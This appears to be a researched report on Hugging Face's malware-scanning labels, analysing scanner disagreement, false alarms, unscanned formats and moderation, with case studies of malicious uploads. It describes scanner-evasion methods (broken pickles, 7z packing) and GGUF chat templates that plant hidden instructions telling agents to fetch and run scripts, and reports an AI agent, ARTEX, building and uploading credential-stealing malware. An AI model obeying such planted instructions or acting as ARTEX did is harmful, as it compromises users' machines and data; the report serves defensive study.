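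The two skops exploits got a "Safe" label because no scanner supported the format. JFrog returned "not a model" and picklescan returned "not a pickle", which at least suggest that they had not checked the contents. Protect AI returned "No issue", although it had defined no threats for skops files. The rule treated these results as safe because none was a warning. Hugging Face itself had introduced skops in 2022, and the library's documentation offered it as a secure alternative to pickle.

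The second Keras exploit got no overall label. Protect AI had marked it "Suspicious", but JFrog's result stayed at "Queued", even though the researchers had uploaded all the files to the same repository at the same time. The same thing happened when they uploaded it again. A visitor who relied on the overall label would not have known that Protect AI had flagged the file.

Protect AI never returned a result for the third Keras exploit, but the hub still labeled the file. The hub may treat an empty result as finished and a queued one as unfinished. Or it may have published the label early because JFrog had already returned "Unsafe" and no other verdict could have made the label more severe. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

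The eleven files are more useful for showing how the rule treats disagreement between scanners, unsupported formats and delays than for estimating how often the hub's labels are wrong. There are too few files for that estimate, and the researchers built most of the malicious ones around new flaws that a scanner was likely to miss.

### How false alarms add up

Some simple arithmetic shows why adding scanners can make the label less trustworthy. The numbers here are illustrative, not measurements of the hub. Suppose four scanners each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless files, and their mistakes are independent, so that an error by one makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. A harmless file avoids a warning only if all four scanners pass it:

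0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.961

The remaining 3.9% of harmless files get at least one false alarm, which is enough to flag the file under the most-severe rule. For harmless files, the label is therefore wrong almost four times as often as any single scanner. A fifth scanner with the same error rate would raise the share of harmless files flagged to 4.9%.

Real scanners tend to make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the combined false-alarm rate. Trail of Bits argues in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that existing pickle scanners all check for known unsafe imports from a fixed list, though JFrog would dispute this description of its own scanner. If several scanners list `getattr`, they will all flag the same harmless model that imports it, and the hub will mislabel one file instead of several. If all four scanners always made identical mistakes, the combined rate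 would stay at 1%.

Shared mistakes also reduce the benefit of several scanners. Suppose each of four scanners misses half of all malicious files. If their misses are independent, all four will miss the same file only one time in sixteen, so the label flags about 94% of malicious files. If they all miss the same files, the label flags only half.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms on a hub this large. Suppose it has 3.27 million repositories, slightly more than the number of models it listed in October 2026. If the scanners' combined results give a false alarm for 0.1% of the harmless ones, about 3,270 repositories will carry an undeserved warning.

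The chance that a warning is correct depends on what share of repositories are malicious. If one in 10,000 were, the hub would have 327 malicious repositories. A label that caught 94% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless repositories would produce about 307 correct warnings and 3,270 false ones, so more than nine in ten warnings would be wrong.

The hub's second step adds errors, because one file labeled unsafe triggers the message for the whole repository. If each file had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a repository with ten files would have about a 1% chance of an undeserved message. A publisher who keeps many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, is therefore more likely to get an undeserved message than one who uploads a single file.

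Publishers can find it hard to get a false warning removed. In *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, a user from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, wrote that the hub had recently marked some of CIRCL's repositories as unsafe, including one with a model that rates the severity of software vulnerabilities. The user was fairly sure that the warning was a mistake and asked how to report it. The person who replied didn't know the procedure and linked to Hugging Face's documentation on pickle scanning, which includes an email address for reporting anything that seems unsafe but no process for appealing a warning.

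### JFrog's 96%

When JFrog joined the hub in March 2025, it published the best-known figure on false alarms. It examined all the models Hugging Face had marked "Unsafe" because of pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% were harmless. JFrog wrote that many of the mistakes came from treating any use of `getattr` as dangerous.

The same announcement also promises that JFrog's scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives", and its conclusion refers to a 96% reduction in false positives. This is a different measure from the share of warnings that are false. Suppose the hub had put warnings on 1,000 models and 960 of them were harmless, so that 96% of the warnings were false alarms. If JFrog's scanner correctly cleared all 960, it would reduce the number of warnings by 96% but remove 100% of the false alarms. If it removed only 96% of the false alarms, it would clear about 922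 models and leave 38 harmless ones with a warning.

JFrog's measurement supports the first statement, about the share of warnings that were wrong. To support the second statement, JFrog would have to show how many of the harmless models its own scanner had cleared and how many malicious ones it had cleared by mistake. JFrog itself decided which models were harmless, and its announcement mentions no outside check. It was also advertising a competing scanner when it published the result.

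The 96% figure is still plausible. In the illustration above, with 307 correct warnings, false alarms would make up 96% of all warnings if the hub mislabelled just 0.23% of harmless repositories. A high share of false alarms is normal when nearly every scanned file is harmless, and it doesn't mean the scanners are wrong about most files.

The figure also covers only pickles that the hub had marked "Unsafe". JFrog separately counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. It blamed this partly on scanners that flag every Lambda layer without checking the code inside. In the Milan test, JFrog's own scanner marked both harmless Lambda files as "Unsafe", which shows that JFrog had not solved the problem it criticised in others. The results for these two files don't refute the claim about pickles.

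If the label is always the most severe verdict, as the Milan researchers observed, then a "No issue" from JFrog can't cancel an "Unsafe" from another scanner. Adding JFrog could make a file's label more severe, but never less. The harmless test file with the `getattr` call would therefore keep its "Unsafe" label even after JFrog had explained why it was harmless. Such false alarms will remain in the overall label unless Hugging Face makes an exception to the rule or another scanner changes its verdict. JFrog's scanner can still reduce them for someone who opens the individual results and trusts JFrog over the others, or for a company that uses JFrog's product on its own.

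### "Dangerous" and "malicious"

JFrog warns customers in its Xray documentation that Hugging Face can mark a model "Dangerous" when Xray does not, and that Xray can find a model malicious when Hugging Face has not marked it. ("Dangerous" is JFrog's word; the labels in the examples above are "Safe" and "Unsafe".) If a company checks models with Xray, its software may therefore allow a model that has a warning on the hub, or block one that has none.

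Some of these disagreements come from errors, as with the first Keras exploit. Others arise because the companies check for different things. JFrog checks whether the code in a model is malicious, and says its system is good at clearing harmless models from research. Protect AI flags any ability to run arbitrary code. A researcher's demonstration that runs a harmless command could therefore fail Protect AI's test and pass JFrog's, even if both companies read the file correctly.

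When scanners define "unsafe" differently, the most-severe rule gives the file the label produced by the broadest definition. "Unsafe" on the hub then means roughly that at least one company's scanner flagged something in the file. That is useful to know, but it is weaker than a finding that the file would harm the person who opens it. Mend makes this difference clearer than a single badge does by separating the warnings it has confirmed, refuted and not yet checked.

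### Should the hub show one warning or the disagreement?

The main argument for the most-severe rule is that a missed threat can do more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm may take a user an hour to check and lose a publisher some downloads, while a missed reverse shell can give an attacker control of the user's computer. Scanners also specialise, so it would make little sense to let three that can't read a format outvote the one that can.

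The Milan results support this, though the test was small. If the hub had required warnings from at least two scanners, counting "Suspicious" as a warning, it would have lost most of the correct warnings and kept both false alarms. Only one of the seven malicious files, the pickle with the .skops name, would still have had a warning. Both harmless Lambda files would have kept theirs because Protect AI and JFrog had both flagged them.

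Hugging Face could instead let one scanner's verdict override the others. JFrog's would be the obvious candidate, since its scanner tries to determine what embedded code does. Such an override might help with pickles like the one with the `getattr` call. In the Milan test, however, it would have cleared the first Keras exploit, which JFrog had marked "No issue", and left the warnings on the harmless Lambda files. A scanner that is better at judging pickles may be worse at judging a new attack on Keras, so Hugging Face would have to limit the override to formats on which someone had tested the scanner.

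The case for showing disagreement is that a single label discards information the hub already has. Visitors would probably respond differently to a file flagged by every scanner than to one flagged by a single scanner for containing a Lambda layer. Someone able to inspect the file could also start with the specific reason it was flagged. Hugging Face does provide the separate verdicts, but visitors have to find them, and the label doesn't show whether the scanners agreed.

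More detail would not help everyone. When two experts' tools disagree about a file, a user who only wants to find names in a text has no good way to decide which is right and needs a recommendation. If the hub replaced its label with five verdicts, many people might pick the most convenient one, and an attacker would need only one "No issue" to make a malicious file look acceptable.

Hugging Face can avoid this by keeping the most severe verdict as its warning and showing beside it how many scanners flagged the file and what they found. A label could read "Unsafe: flagged by 1 of 4 scanners, custom Keras layer". This would preserve the correct warnings in the Milan test and show publishers more clearly what to dispute. A file flagged by one scanner and still waiting to be scanned by another could be labelled "Suspicious, one scan pending", so that a stalled scan would no longer hide the warning.

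The "Safe" label needs a larger change, because the most-severe rule doesn't justify it when no scanner has examined the file. Digregorio and colleagues ask hubs for more transparent labels, and they object especially to Protect AI's "No issue" on the skops files, where a neutral result would have been more informative. Hugging Face could reserve "Safe" for files that at least one suitable scanner had checked, and label the rest "Not checked". The existing verdicts don't contain enough information to do this. Protect AI returned "No issue" both for a skops file it had no rules for and for a harmless Keras model it did have rules for, so the scanning companies would first have to report which formats they had checked.

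## What does it mean when a file carries no warning?

A visitor who finds no warning on a file may be looking at a file that the scanners read and found harmless, one that they could not read, or one that they have not reached yet. The repository may also contain something harmful in a part that the scanners do not assess. The visitor can draw a different conclusion in each case:

| What happened | What the visitor may see | What a downloader can infer |
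|---|---|---|
| A suitable scanner read the file and found nothing | "No issue" and a "Safe" badge | The file matched no threat that the scanner could recognise at the time |
| No scanner could read the format | Often the same, sometimes with "not a model" or "not a pickle" among the separate results | Nothing about what is in the file |
| The scan is waiting | "Queued", or no badge | Nothing yet |
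| The scan failed | No badge | Nothing, and waiting may not help |
| The danger is in code or text beside the weights | A "Safe" badge on the weights | The weights may be harmless, but the repository may not be |

### What a clean result rules out

A clean result is evidence only against the threats the scanner looks for. Hugging Face warns in its documentation that its pickle check is "not 100% foolproof".

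In 2025, the security company Trail of Bits built a malicious pickle to get past the scanners and uploaded it to a test repository on the hub. No scanner flagged the file. The company withheld the details. This single test shows that a malicious pickle can get past the scanners, but not how often that happens.

Trail of Bits blamed the scanners' lists of dangerous imports, since nobody can list every dangerous import in every Python library. Its own tool, Fickling, instead uses a list of allowed imports, which the company built from 3,000 pickle files in the hub's most popular repositories. In the company's own benchmark, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the harmless ones, but the company had made the malicious files itself by adding attacks to ordinary models. Still, when Fickling passes a file, somebody has approved every import in it, which is a stronger assurance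 than a scanner not recognising any of them as dangerous.

The value of a clean result also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose again that one repository in 10,000 is malicious and that the scanners catch 94% of the malicious ones. A million repositories would include 100 malicious ones, and six of those would have no warning. If the scanners could not read the format, all 100 would have no warning. Nearly every unflagged repository is harmless in both cases, but an unflagged repository is safer than one picked at random only if the scanners can read its format.

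Real attackers can do better than this arithmetic suggests, because they can check the labels on their own uploads and try again. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* interprets the twelve commits to the fake Qwen2 model as a sign that the attacker was refining the harmful file, though nothing shows whether the attacker was also watching the scan results.

### Formats that the scanners cannot read

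The most detailed measurement of the hub's coverage is out of date because it was made before the hub added any outside company's scanner. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) examined the 4,023 most downloaded repositories as of March 2024. They found 13,466 model files that used what they call unsafe serialization. Hugging Face had flagged 5,137 of them, or 38%.

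Serialization means saving a model to a file. Casey and colleagues call a serialization format unsafe if its files can carry code, so an ordinary PyTorch model from a well-known company counts as unsafe even if it contains nothing harmful. To test the risk of an attack, they added harmless code to their own copies of 10,528 files, and it ran in 96% of them.

Their definition of unsafe is broad enough to include ONNX, although the code they added to ONNX files ran only if the user executed it separately. "Flagged" also covers the mild yellow or grey marks that the hub put on many ordinary imports, including a PyTorch function that rebuilds a block of numbers. The 38% is therefore the share of files that got a notice of any kind.

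The paper's separate counts, put together, show how much the result depended on the format:

| Format | Files | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8,058 | 4,898 | 3,160 |
| NumPy | 2,357 | 0 | 2,357 |
| ONNX | 1,919 | 0 | 1,919 |
| HDF5 | 581 | 0 | 581 |
| Plain pickle | 539 | 238 | 301 |
| Joblib and TorchScript | 12 | 1 | 11 |

In March 2024, a missing warning on a NumPy, ONNX or HDF5 file gave a visitor no information about dangerous code, because the hub's import check covered only pickle and formats based on it. Casey and colleagues give this as the main reason files went unflagged, and the three formats account for 58% of those files. It does not explain why 3,160 PyTorch files also went unflagged, since the check could read their format.

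Hardly any of the files in the study were attacks, so it does not show that the hub missed 62% of attacks. To look for real attacks, the researchers opened 12,973 models in an isolated environment and recorded what each did to the computer. Their software picked out 86 for a closer look, and the researchers judged 14 of them to be malicious. Nine of the 14 opened a reverse shell. The other five opened a web browser or ran a trivial command, and their makers were probably experimenting. The researchers looked up one of the nine on the hub and found that Hugging Face had flagged its use of `exec`.

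Hugging Face has since added Guardian, JFrog's scanner and VirusTotal, and Cisco has supplied an updated ClamAV. Between them, Guardian's and JFrog's scanners are designed to read all three of the formats that had no flags in 2024. Scanning can still miss malicious files in less common formats, such as the skops files that the hub labelled "Safe" in the Milan test.

A file can also carry no warning because it is too large to scan. ClamAV cannot scan files over 2 GB, as a user pointed out on Hugging Face's forum in *ClamAV - Scanning Files Larger than 2GB*. In July 2026 Hugging Face still wrote that it ran every file through ClamAV, and mentioned no limit. By late November its documentation limited the virus scan to files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI news site. Many language models are far larger, so a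 missing virus warning on their weights may only mean that ClamAV never scanned them.

### Scans that have not finished

A scan normally takes a few minutes, so a missing badge on a new file is a reason to wait. If the badge is still missing the next day, the scan has probably stalled or failed, and the visitor knows no more about the file than if the hub had no scanners. The same applies to a single scanner's "Queued" result, even when the others have finished, because that scanner may be the only one able to detect an attack.

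The fake Qwen2 model still had scans in the queue after three days. A visitor could have found a better clue in the list of files. The settings described a model with about 300 MB of weights, but the weights file was only 10.2 KB, roughly 30,000 times too small. None of the results on the page flagged the mismatch.

### Two GGUF campaigns

In November 2026 two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, published malicious GGUF models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub on 26 November and found five malicious ones, two from Mir2k and three from timdedid. All five offered "uncensored" models.

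Both accounts used the GGUF file's chat template to add instructions that never appeared in the chat window. Pillar Security had described this danger in July 2025 in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. The company called the security scanning of GGUF files insufficient and wrote that people assume a model with thousands of downloads is safe because others use it.

On 22 November, a new account called Mir2k created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. Mir2k uploaded its two working models on 22 and 24 November. Each file already contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer, but the trojan could not start by itself and the chat template was clean. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that Mir2k replaced both templates on 26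 November. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command, which started the trojan if the user copied and ran it.

The trojan could steal passwords saved in web browsers, record what the user typed, and capture images from the screen and webcam. It also looked for cryptocurrency wallets and mined cryptocurrency on the computer when the owner was away.

The three timdedid repositories contained the same small model and targeted AI agents that can run commands on a computer. If a user's message included the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody outside the campaign knows what it did. Unlike Mir2k, timdedid is not known to have changed its templates after uploading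 them.

By 27 November the five models had 2,428 downloads:

| Repository | Downloads |
|---|---|
| Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | 1,488 |
| Mir2k/Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | 458 |
| The three timdedid repositories together | 482 |

Düzgün cautions that downloads are not people, although the article's title refers to these downloads as "victims". According to KIberblick, nobody knows how many computers were infected. Many of those who downloaded the files may never have run the command.

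ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this finding to the researcher's own tests, so it may not match the result of every scanner on the hub. Neither result is surprising. A GGUF file is not a pickle, so a pickle scanner has no imports to list. The "9B" in the name of the more popular Mir2k model stands for nine billion numbers, which take up more than 2 GB even at two bits each, so the model was probably too large for the hub's virus scan.

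The templates would also be difficult to detect with a scanner that looks for malicious code, because they used ordinary template features to add sentences to a conversation and did not themselves attack the computer. The scanner would have to recognise an added sentence as an instruction for a person or an agent to run something harmful. Düzgün released a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model.

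This problem extends beyond GGUF. Models in safetensors and PyTorch formats have the same kind of template, usually in a separate text file. Someone who chooses safetensors to avoid malicious weights can still receive a harmful template from the same repository.

### Why an earlier result may not apply

Mir2k's change of template shows why a scan result is valid only for one file at one commit. A reviewer who read the template on 24 November and found it harmless would have been right, but anyone who downloaded the newest version two days later would have received a different template. Because a GGUF file holds the template and the weights together, the change also produced a new file with a new hash, and findings about the old file did not apply to it.

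Pinning one of the Mir2k models to a commit from before 26 November would have avoided the harmful template, but the pinned file would still have contained the trojan. Similarly, a hash can confirm that a file is unchanged but not that it was safe to begin with.

A hash can help people find other copies of a file already known to be harmful. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick found that a timdedid model was still available that day on Ollama, another service for downloading models. Its published hash matched that of one of the malicious files. The page showed 173 downloads.

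### A repository with code and no weights

Two days before Düzgün's scan, an AI agent published malware on the hub. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how JFrog's researchers traced the campaign to ARTEX, a cyberattack agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has high confidence that ARTEX built, uploaded and tested the malware, but nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

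On 24 November a new account published a repository called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. It looked like a version of Meta's Llama language model, but its files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The settings file pointed to Python code in the repository that would run if a user loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` turned on. The same program was also in two pickle files, the type of file that the hub's scanners are best at checking.

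Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine. As designed, it sent what it found there to a Hugging Face repository, and so published the agent's OpenAI access key, a database password and the agent's task list. JFrog used these leaks to work out what had built the malware.

The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how software loaded one component of a model. Five hours after the first upload, and under a new account name, it published mistral-7b-utterance. The repository had code but no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The code searched for files and settings found on servers that run models for many users, and JFrog thought it was aimed at one service. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The only stolen data JFrog found came from the agent itself.

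The pickle check had nothing to examine in the second repository. ClamAV scans Python code, but it was unlikely to have a signature for a program the agent had just written. Hugging Face says JFrog's scanner is for model files and code inside model weights, so it appears not to cover a Python script stored beside the weights.

Attackers had already used an accompanying script to reach a much larger audience. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it included a Python file that downloaded password-stealing malware onto Windows computers. The repository was among the hub's top trending projects and showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. A user who checked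 only the format of the weights would have missed the malicious Python file.

A "Safe" badge on a weights file is therefore no reason to turn on `trust_remote_code`. ThreatRoundup advises users to read a repository's Python files before running them, and to pin the download to a specific commit. A user who reads the code but doesn't pin the download is still exposed to later changes like the one Mir2k made.

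## Are flagged files blocked, removed or still downloaded?

An "Unsafe" label does not by itself stop anyone from downloading a file. Hugging Face's documentation on malware scanning describes only two consequences, a warning to visitors and advice to the owner to remove the file. It mentions no automatic block or deadline for the owner. VirusTotal similarly described its results, when it joined the hub, as a way to help users understand the risks before they download.

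Hugging Face can also disable a repository, which cuts off public access to it. Staff moderators can do this if they decide that content breaks the rules, often after someone reports it. A file can therefore stay up for years with an "Unsafe" label, and a malicious file can be taken down within hours of a report even if no scanner flagged it.

### What the hub still serves

Hugging Face's demonstration repository, mcpotato/42-eicar-street, has a file containing the EICAR test text, a harmless string that antivirus programs are designed to detect so that people can check they work. In February 2025 the page for this file, *eicar_test_file_bis*, had an "Unsafe" badge next to the usual options to view the raw file and copy a download link. The flagged file had been there for about two years. The repository was still public in August 2026.

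Anyone who receives a copied download link can use it without opening the page with the badge. Flagged files also seem to be available through the hub's API, the interface that download clients use. Before it became a partner, Protect AI reported that people who downloaded through software got no warning from the hub, even for datasets in which ClamAV had found a virus. Cloudsmith, which sells a gateway for companies, offers a rule that quarantines models the hub's scans have marked unsafe, which customers would have little use for if the hub already refused to serve those models.

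Hugging Face has also left up other people's flagged files, not just those in the demonstration repository, which could be a special case because an employee runs it. In September 2025, nine days after the upload, the page of ank13's *testing-malicious-models* showed the message "This model has 2 files scanned as unsafe". The uploader had said the files were for security research. Sonatype's *AI Model Security* found that Hugging Face had marked totally-harmless-model, the repository whose file opens a web browser, "unsafe" and left it up, but had removed other models that users had reported as malicious.

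Even if the owner deletes a flagged file, someone who has pinned a download to an earlier commit can presumably still get it.

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to remove any content it has a concern about, at its sole discretion, so it has the right to block flagged files but has not promised to do so. Hugging Face provides content "as is", and people download it at their own risk. For a free service, the terms limit the company's liability to $50, with exceptions for fraud, gross negligence and similar misconduct.

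### How moderation works

Hugging Face's content policy bans malicious code. A copy on ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies, lists malware among the restricted content "subject to immediate action". The policy does not define "immediate" in hours or state that a scanner's verdict is enough to trigger action.

Any user can report a repository from a menu on its page by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writing a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion on the repository. A public report can warn other visitors before staff respond, but it also alerts an attacker. Security companies usually contact Hugging Face's security team directly, as the researchers did in both cases described below.

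Hugging Face's staff make the decision. ConductAtlas quotes the actions they may take after reviewing a report:

- ask the owner to cooperate or change the content
- "unrank" the content
- add a tag saying it is not for all audiences
- remove the content or disable access to it
- restrict interactions
- suspend or close the account

Staff have a lot of discretion. When Hugging Face took down the GLM-5.3 model advertised for offensive hacking, Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed that model but not similar ones. The company did not respond. These models are harder to judge than a password stealer, because removing a model's tendency to refuse requests does not prove that whoever did it intended the model for attacks.

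An owner can sometimes get a disabled page back. In the hub discussion *Illegal or restricted content* (no-mad), a staff member told the owner of a Space that Hugging Face had flagged it after a private report. The problem was an image gallery, not malware. The owner could still open and edit the Space, and staff would reinstate it once the owner had removed the offending images or added safeguards. Owners who disagree with a moderation decision can complain to Hugging Face by email or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

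### What happens to existing copies

Disabling a repository stops new public downloads, but it does not affect files that people already have. After Hugging Face disabled the five malicious GGUF models in November 2026, KIberblick advised companies to look for them on servers, in model caches and in the internal registries where companies keep their own copies of approved models. It recommended comparing hashes as well as names, because someone may have renamed a file.

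Copies on the hub can also outlast the original. Under its terms, when Hugging Face closes an account, it will try to delete the account's repositories within 90 days, but not copies made by other users. The demonstration repository has a derived model and a Space connected to it, even though it contains nothing useful. These are separate repositories, so disabling the original would not necessarily disable them.

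Hugging Face has no control over copies on other hubs. One of the November models was still available from Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the original, and Faisal reported that its harmful template was intact. People can also move models deliberately to avoid a ban. 404 Media reported that when the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models depicting real people, its users organised to archive them and uploaded many to Hugging Face. Fewer people would volunteer to preserve malware, but an attacker needs only a new account to upload it again.

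### The nullifAI models

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two repositories on Hugging Face, one of them named glockr1/ballr7, containing malicious PyTorch models that the hub had not marked unsafe. Each model contained code that identified the victim's operating system and opened a reverse shell to the attacker's server. ReversingLabs named the technique "nullifAI" because it evaded the protections for AI models.

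PyTorch normally packs its pickle data into a ZIP archive, but these models used another compression format, 7z. ReversingLabs thought this was probably why picklescan had not flagged them. The 7z format also prevented PyTorch's usual loading function, `torch.load`, from opening the files, so a victim would have had to unpack them first.

The pickle inside was also broken, with data that became invalid shortly after the malicious instructions at the beginning. To test how a scanner would handle this, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle that wrote a line of text to a new file. Picklescan gave the expected warning. The researchers then inserted one invalid instruction just before the end, and picklescan reported an error and did not detect the dangerous function. Loading the broken pickle in Python also produced an error, but only after the pickle had written the text file.

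The difference arises because Picklescan checked that the whole pickle was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, while Python runs each instruction as it reads it and fails only when it reaches the fault. A user who saw the error might think that the model had failed to load, although the attacker's code had already run.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed picklescan to detect threats in broken pickles. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* gives the same date and describes the removal as quick. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than an active campaign, because they did not imitate a popular model. It published no download figures or upload dates, so the time between upload and discovery is unknown.

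### The fake OpenAI repository

The repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached, or appeared to reach, far more people. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model released in April 2026 that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The fake repository copied OpenAI's description and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. HiddenLayer found that the copy differed in one important way, by adding an instruction to download the whole repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems.

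The `loader.py` script first printed fake training output to look like ordinary machine-learning software. It then called a function whose name suggested it checked the files for damage. On Windows, this function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command downloaded another script, which requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the malware, and started a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other data. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without showing an error.

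The command was on another website, so the attacker could change what the malware did without making a commit, which would have triggered a new scan. A scanner would have had to judge the script by the suspicious way it fetched and ran a command. HiddenLayer does not mention any warning on the repository.

The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its best evidence is the names of the 667 accounts that liked the repository. Of these names, 504 combined a first name, a last name and digits, 153 combined an adjective, a noun and digits, and only ten fit neither pattern.

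HiddenLayer does not analyse the downloads separately, but 244,000 in 18 hours is more than 13,500 an hour for a repository from an unfamiliar publisher. The attacker had a reason to inflate the count, since a high place on the trending list would bring real visitors. Hugging Face's content policy bans offering rewards for likes or otherwise encouraging people to manipulate its figures, as ConductAtlas records.

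HiddenLayer found the malicious code on 7 May 2026 and reported it to Hugging Face's security team. It published an advisory that day describing the repository as still trending. By the morning of 8 May, US Pacific time, HiddenLayer had updated the advisory to say that Hugging Face had confirmed a violation of its terms and removed the repository.

The attack was on the hub before that repository appeared. HiddenLayer traced some of the suspicious accounts to another user, anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer's report. They had names such as anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and each contained a loader that worked in nearly the same way and fetched its command from the same address. HiddenLayer's advisory gives no removal date for these six.

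### How quickly Hugging Face removed malicious models

These two cases can be compared with the two campaigns of November 2026, for which Düzgün, Faisal and ThreatRoundup give most of the dates:

| Case | Upload | First known report | Removal or disabling | Recorded downloads | Warning on the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nullifAI, two repositories | Unknown | 20 January 2025, to Hugging Face | Within 24 hours | Unknown | Not marked unsafe |
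| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | Unknown | 7 May 2026 | By 8 May 2026 | About 244,000, probably inflated | None reported |
| Mir2k and timdedid, five repositories | 21–24 November 2026 | 27 November 2026 | By 28 November 2026 | 2,807 | None reported |
| AI-agent campaign, 13 repositories | 24 November 2026 | 24 November 2026 | 24 November 2026 | Unknown | None on the second model |

Hugging Face acted within about a day of the first known report in all four cases. The time a file is available before anyone reports it is harder to measure and may matter more. The November GGUF models were available for up to a week, and the nullifAI models could have been available for much longer.

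People also kept downloading the GGUF models after Düzgün published the findings on 27 November. Total downloads rose from 2,428 to 2,807 by the following day. Some of the new downloads may have come from researchers who wanted to examine the files.

Hugging Face counts downloads, so none of these totals is the number of people affected. One person may download a model several times, and a company's servers may download it again each time they start. Düzgün therefore treats the count as an upper limit on the number of affected users. That is reasonable for people who downloaded directly from the hub, but one download into a company's internal registry could supply the file to many employees, and the hub's count does not include copies on other sites such as Ollama.

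A download also does not mean an infection, since neither the fake OpenAI malware nor the Mir2k trojan could start until somebody ran a script or command. Some repositories have no download count. Hugging Face does not track downloads of 42-eicar-street, according to the repository's page, so people may have downloaded its files even though the counter is blank.

### The case for warning without blocking

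Hugging Face told ReversingLabs that it could ban pickle files, do nothing about them, or look for a middle way that makes them as safe as possible. It chose the last option. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes its general approach to moderation as weighing the tensions in each context, with discussion inside the company and with users. Neither statement specifically explains why the hub serves files that its own scanners have marked "Unsafe".

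False alarms are the most obvious reason not to block flagged files. If JFrog was right that more than 96% of the pickle models marked "Unsafe" in early 2025 were harmless, blocking them all would have cut off at least 24 harmless models for every malicious one. An undeserved warning drives away some of a model's users, but a block could break every program that downloads the model automatically.

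The damage would be greater if the hub also blocked files marked "Suspicious", such as the Flair model. Hugging Face would also need staff to review publishers' appeals quickly.

Blocking would also affect security research. In another discussion called *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a repository as malicious. Its owner replied that it contained a 44-byte file demonstrating a bug in software that reads GGUF files, and that the page explained the bug and proposed a fix. The user accepted this and apologised for not checking. A person could settle this case by reading the page, but an automatic block based only on the file would have missed the explanation.

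Researchers also use dangerous files on the hub to test its scanners, as the Milan team did, and the company's own demonstration repository needs flagged files to show how the labels work. These are reasons to give researchers access to such files, but not necessarily to let everyone download them without an extra step. An exception for approved researchers would protect most of this work.

### The case for blocking or quarantine

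Blocking a flagged file protects everyone who would otherwise download it, including people who use a download client and never open the web page, whereas a warning protects only those who see and understand it. Blocking is most useful against simple attacks that scanners already recognise. Hugging Face had already flagged one of the reverse-shell models that Casey and colleagues found in 2024, but they could still collect and test it. Blocking would have prevented the download without any improvement in scanning.

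The cases in the table give less support to blocking, because the files usually had no "Unsafe" label to trigger a block. The hub had not flagged the nullifAI models, and no warning is known for the fake OpenAI repository or the malicious GGUF files. However, these cases do not represent all attacks, because security companies tend to publish the ones that got past the scanners, which are more interesting than a crude pickle that every scanner caught. There may be many flagged attacks that nobody has written about, and a block would stop those.

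In an early scan, Protect AI's tool found 3,354 models on Hugging Face that could run arbitrary code when somebody loaded or used them. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them, about 40%, as unsafe. Blocking the models it had marked would have stopped at most the other 2,007, including any harmless ones. Protect AI did not say how many of the 3,354 were malicious, so these figures are not enough to judge whether a block would have been worthwhile.

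Under a quarantine system, the hub would hold each new file until its first scan finished, then release it if no scanner found a problem. This would prevent files from being public before they are scanned. Since a scan normally takes a few minutes, most publishers would hardly notice the delay.

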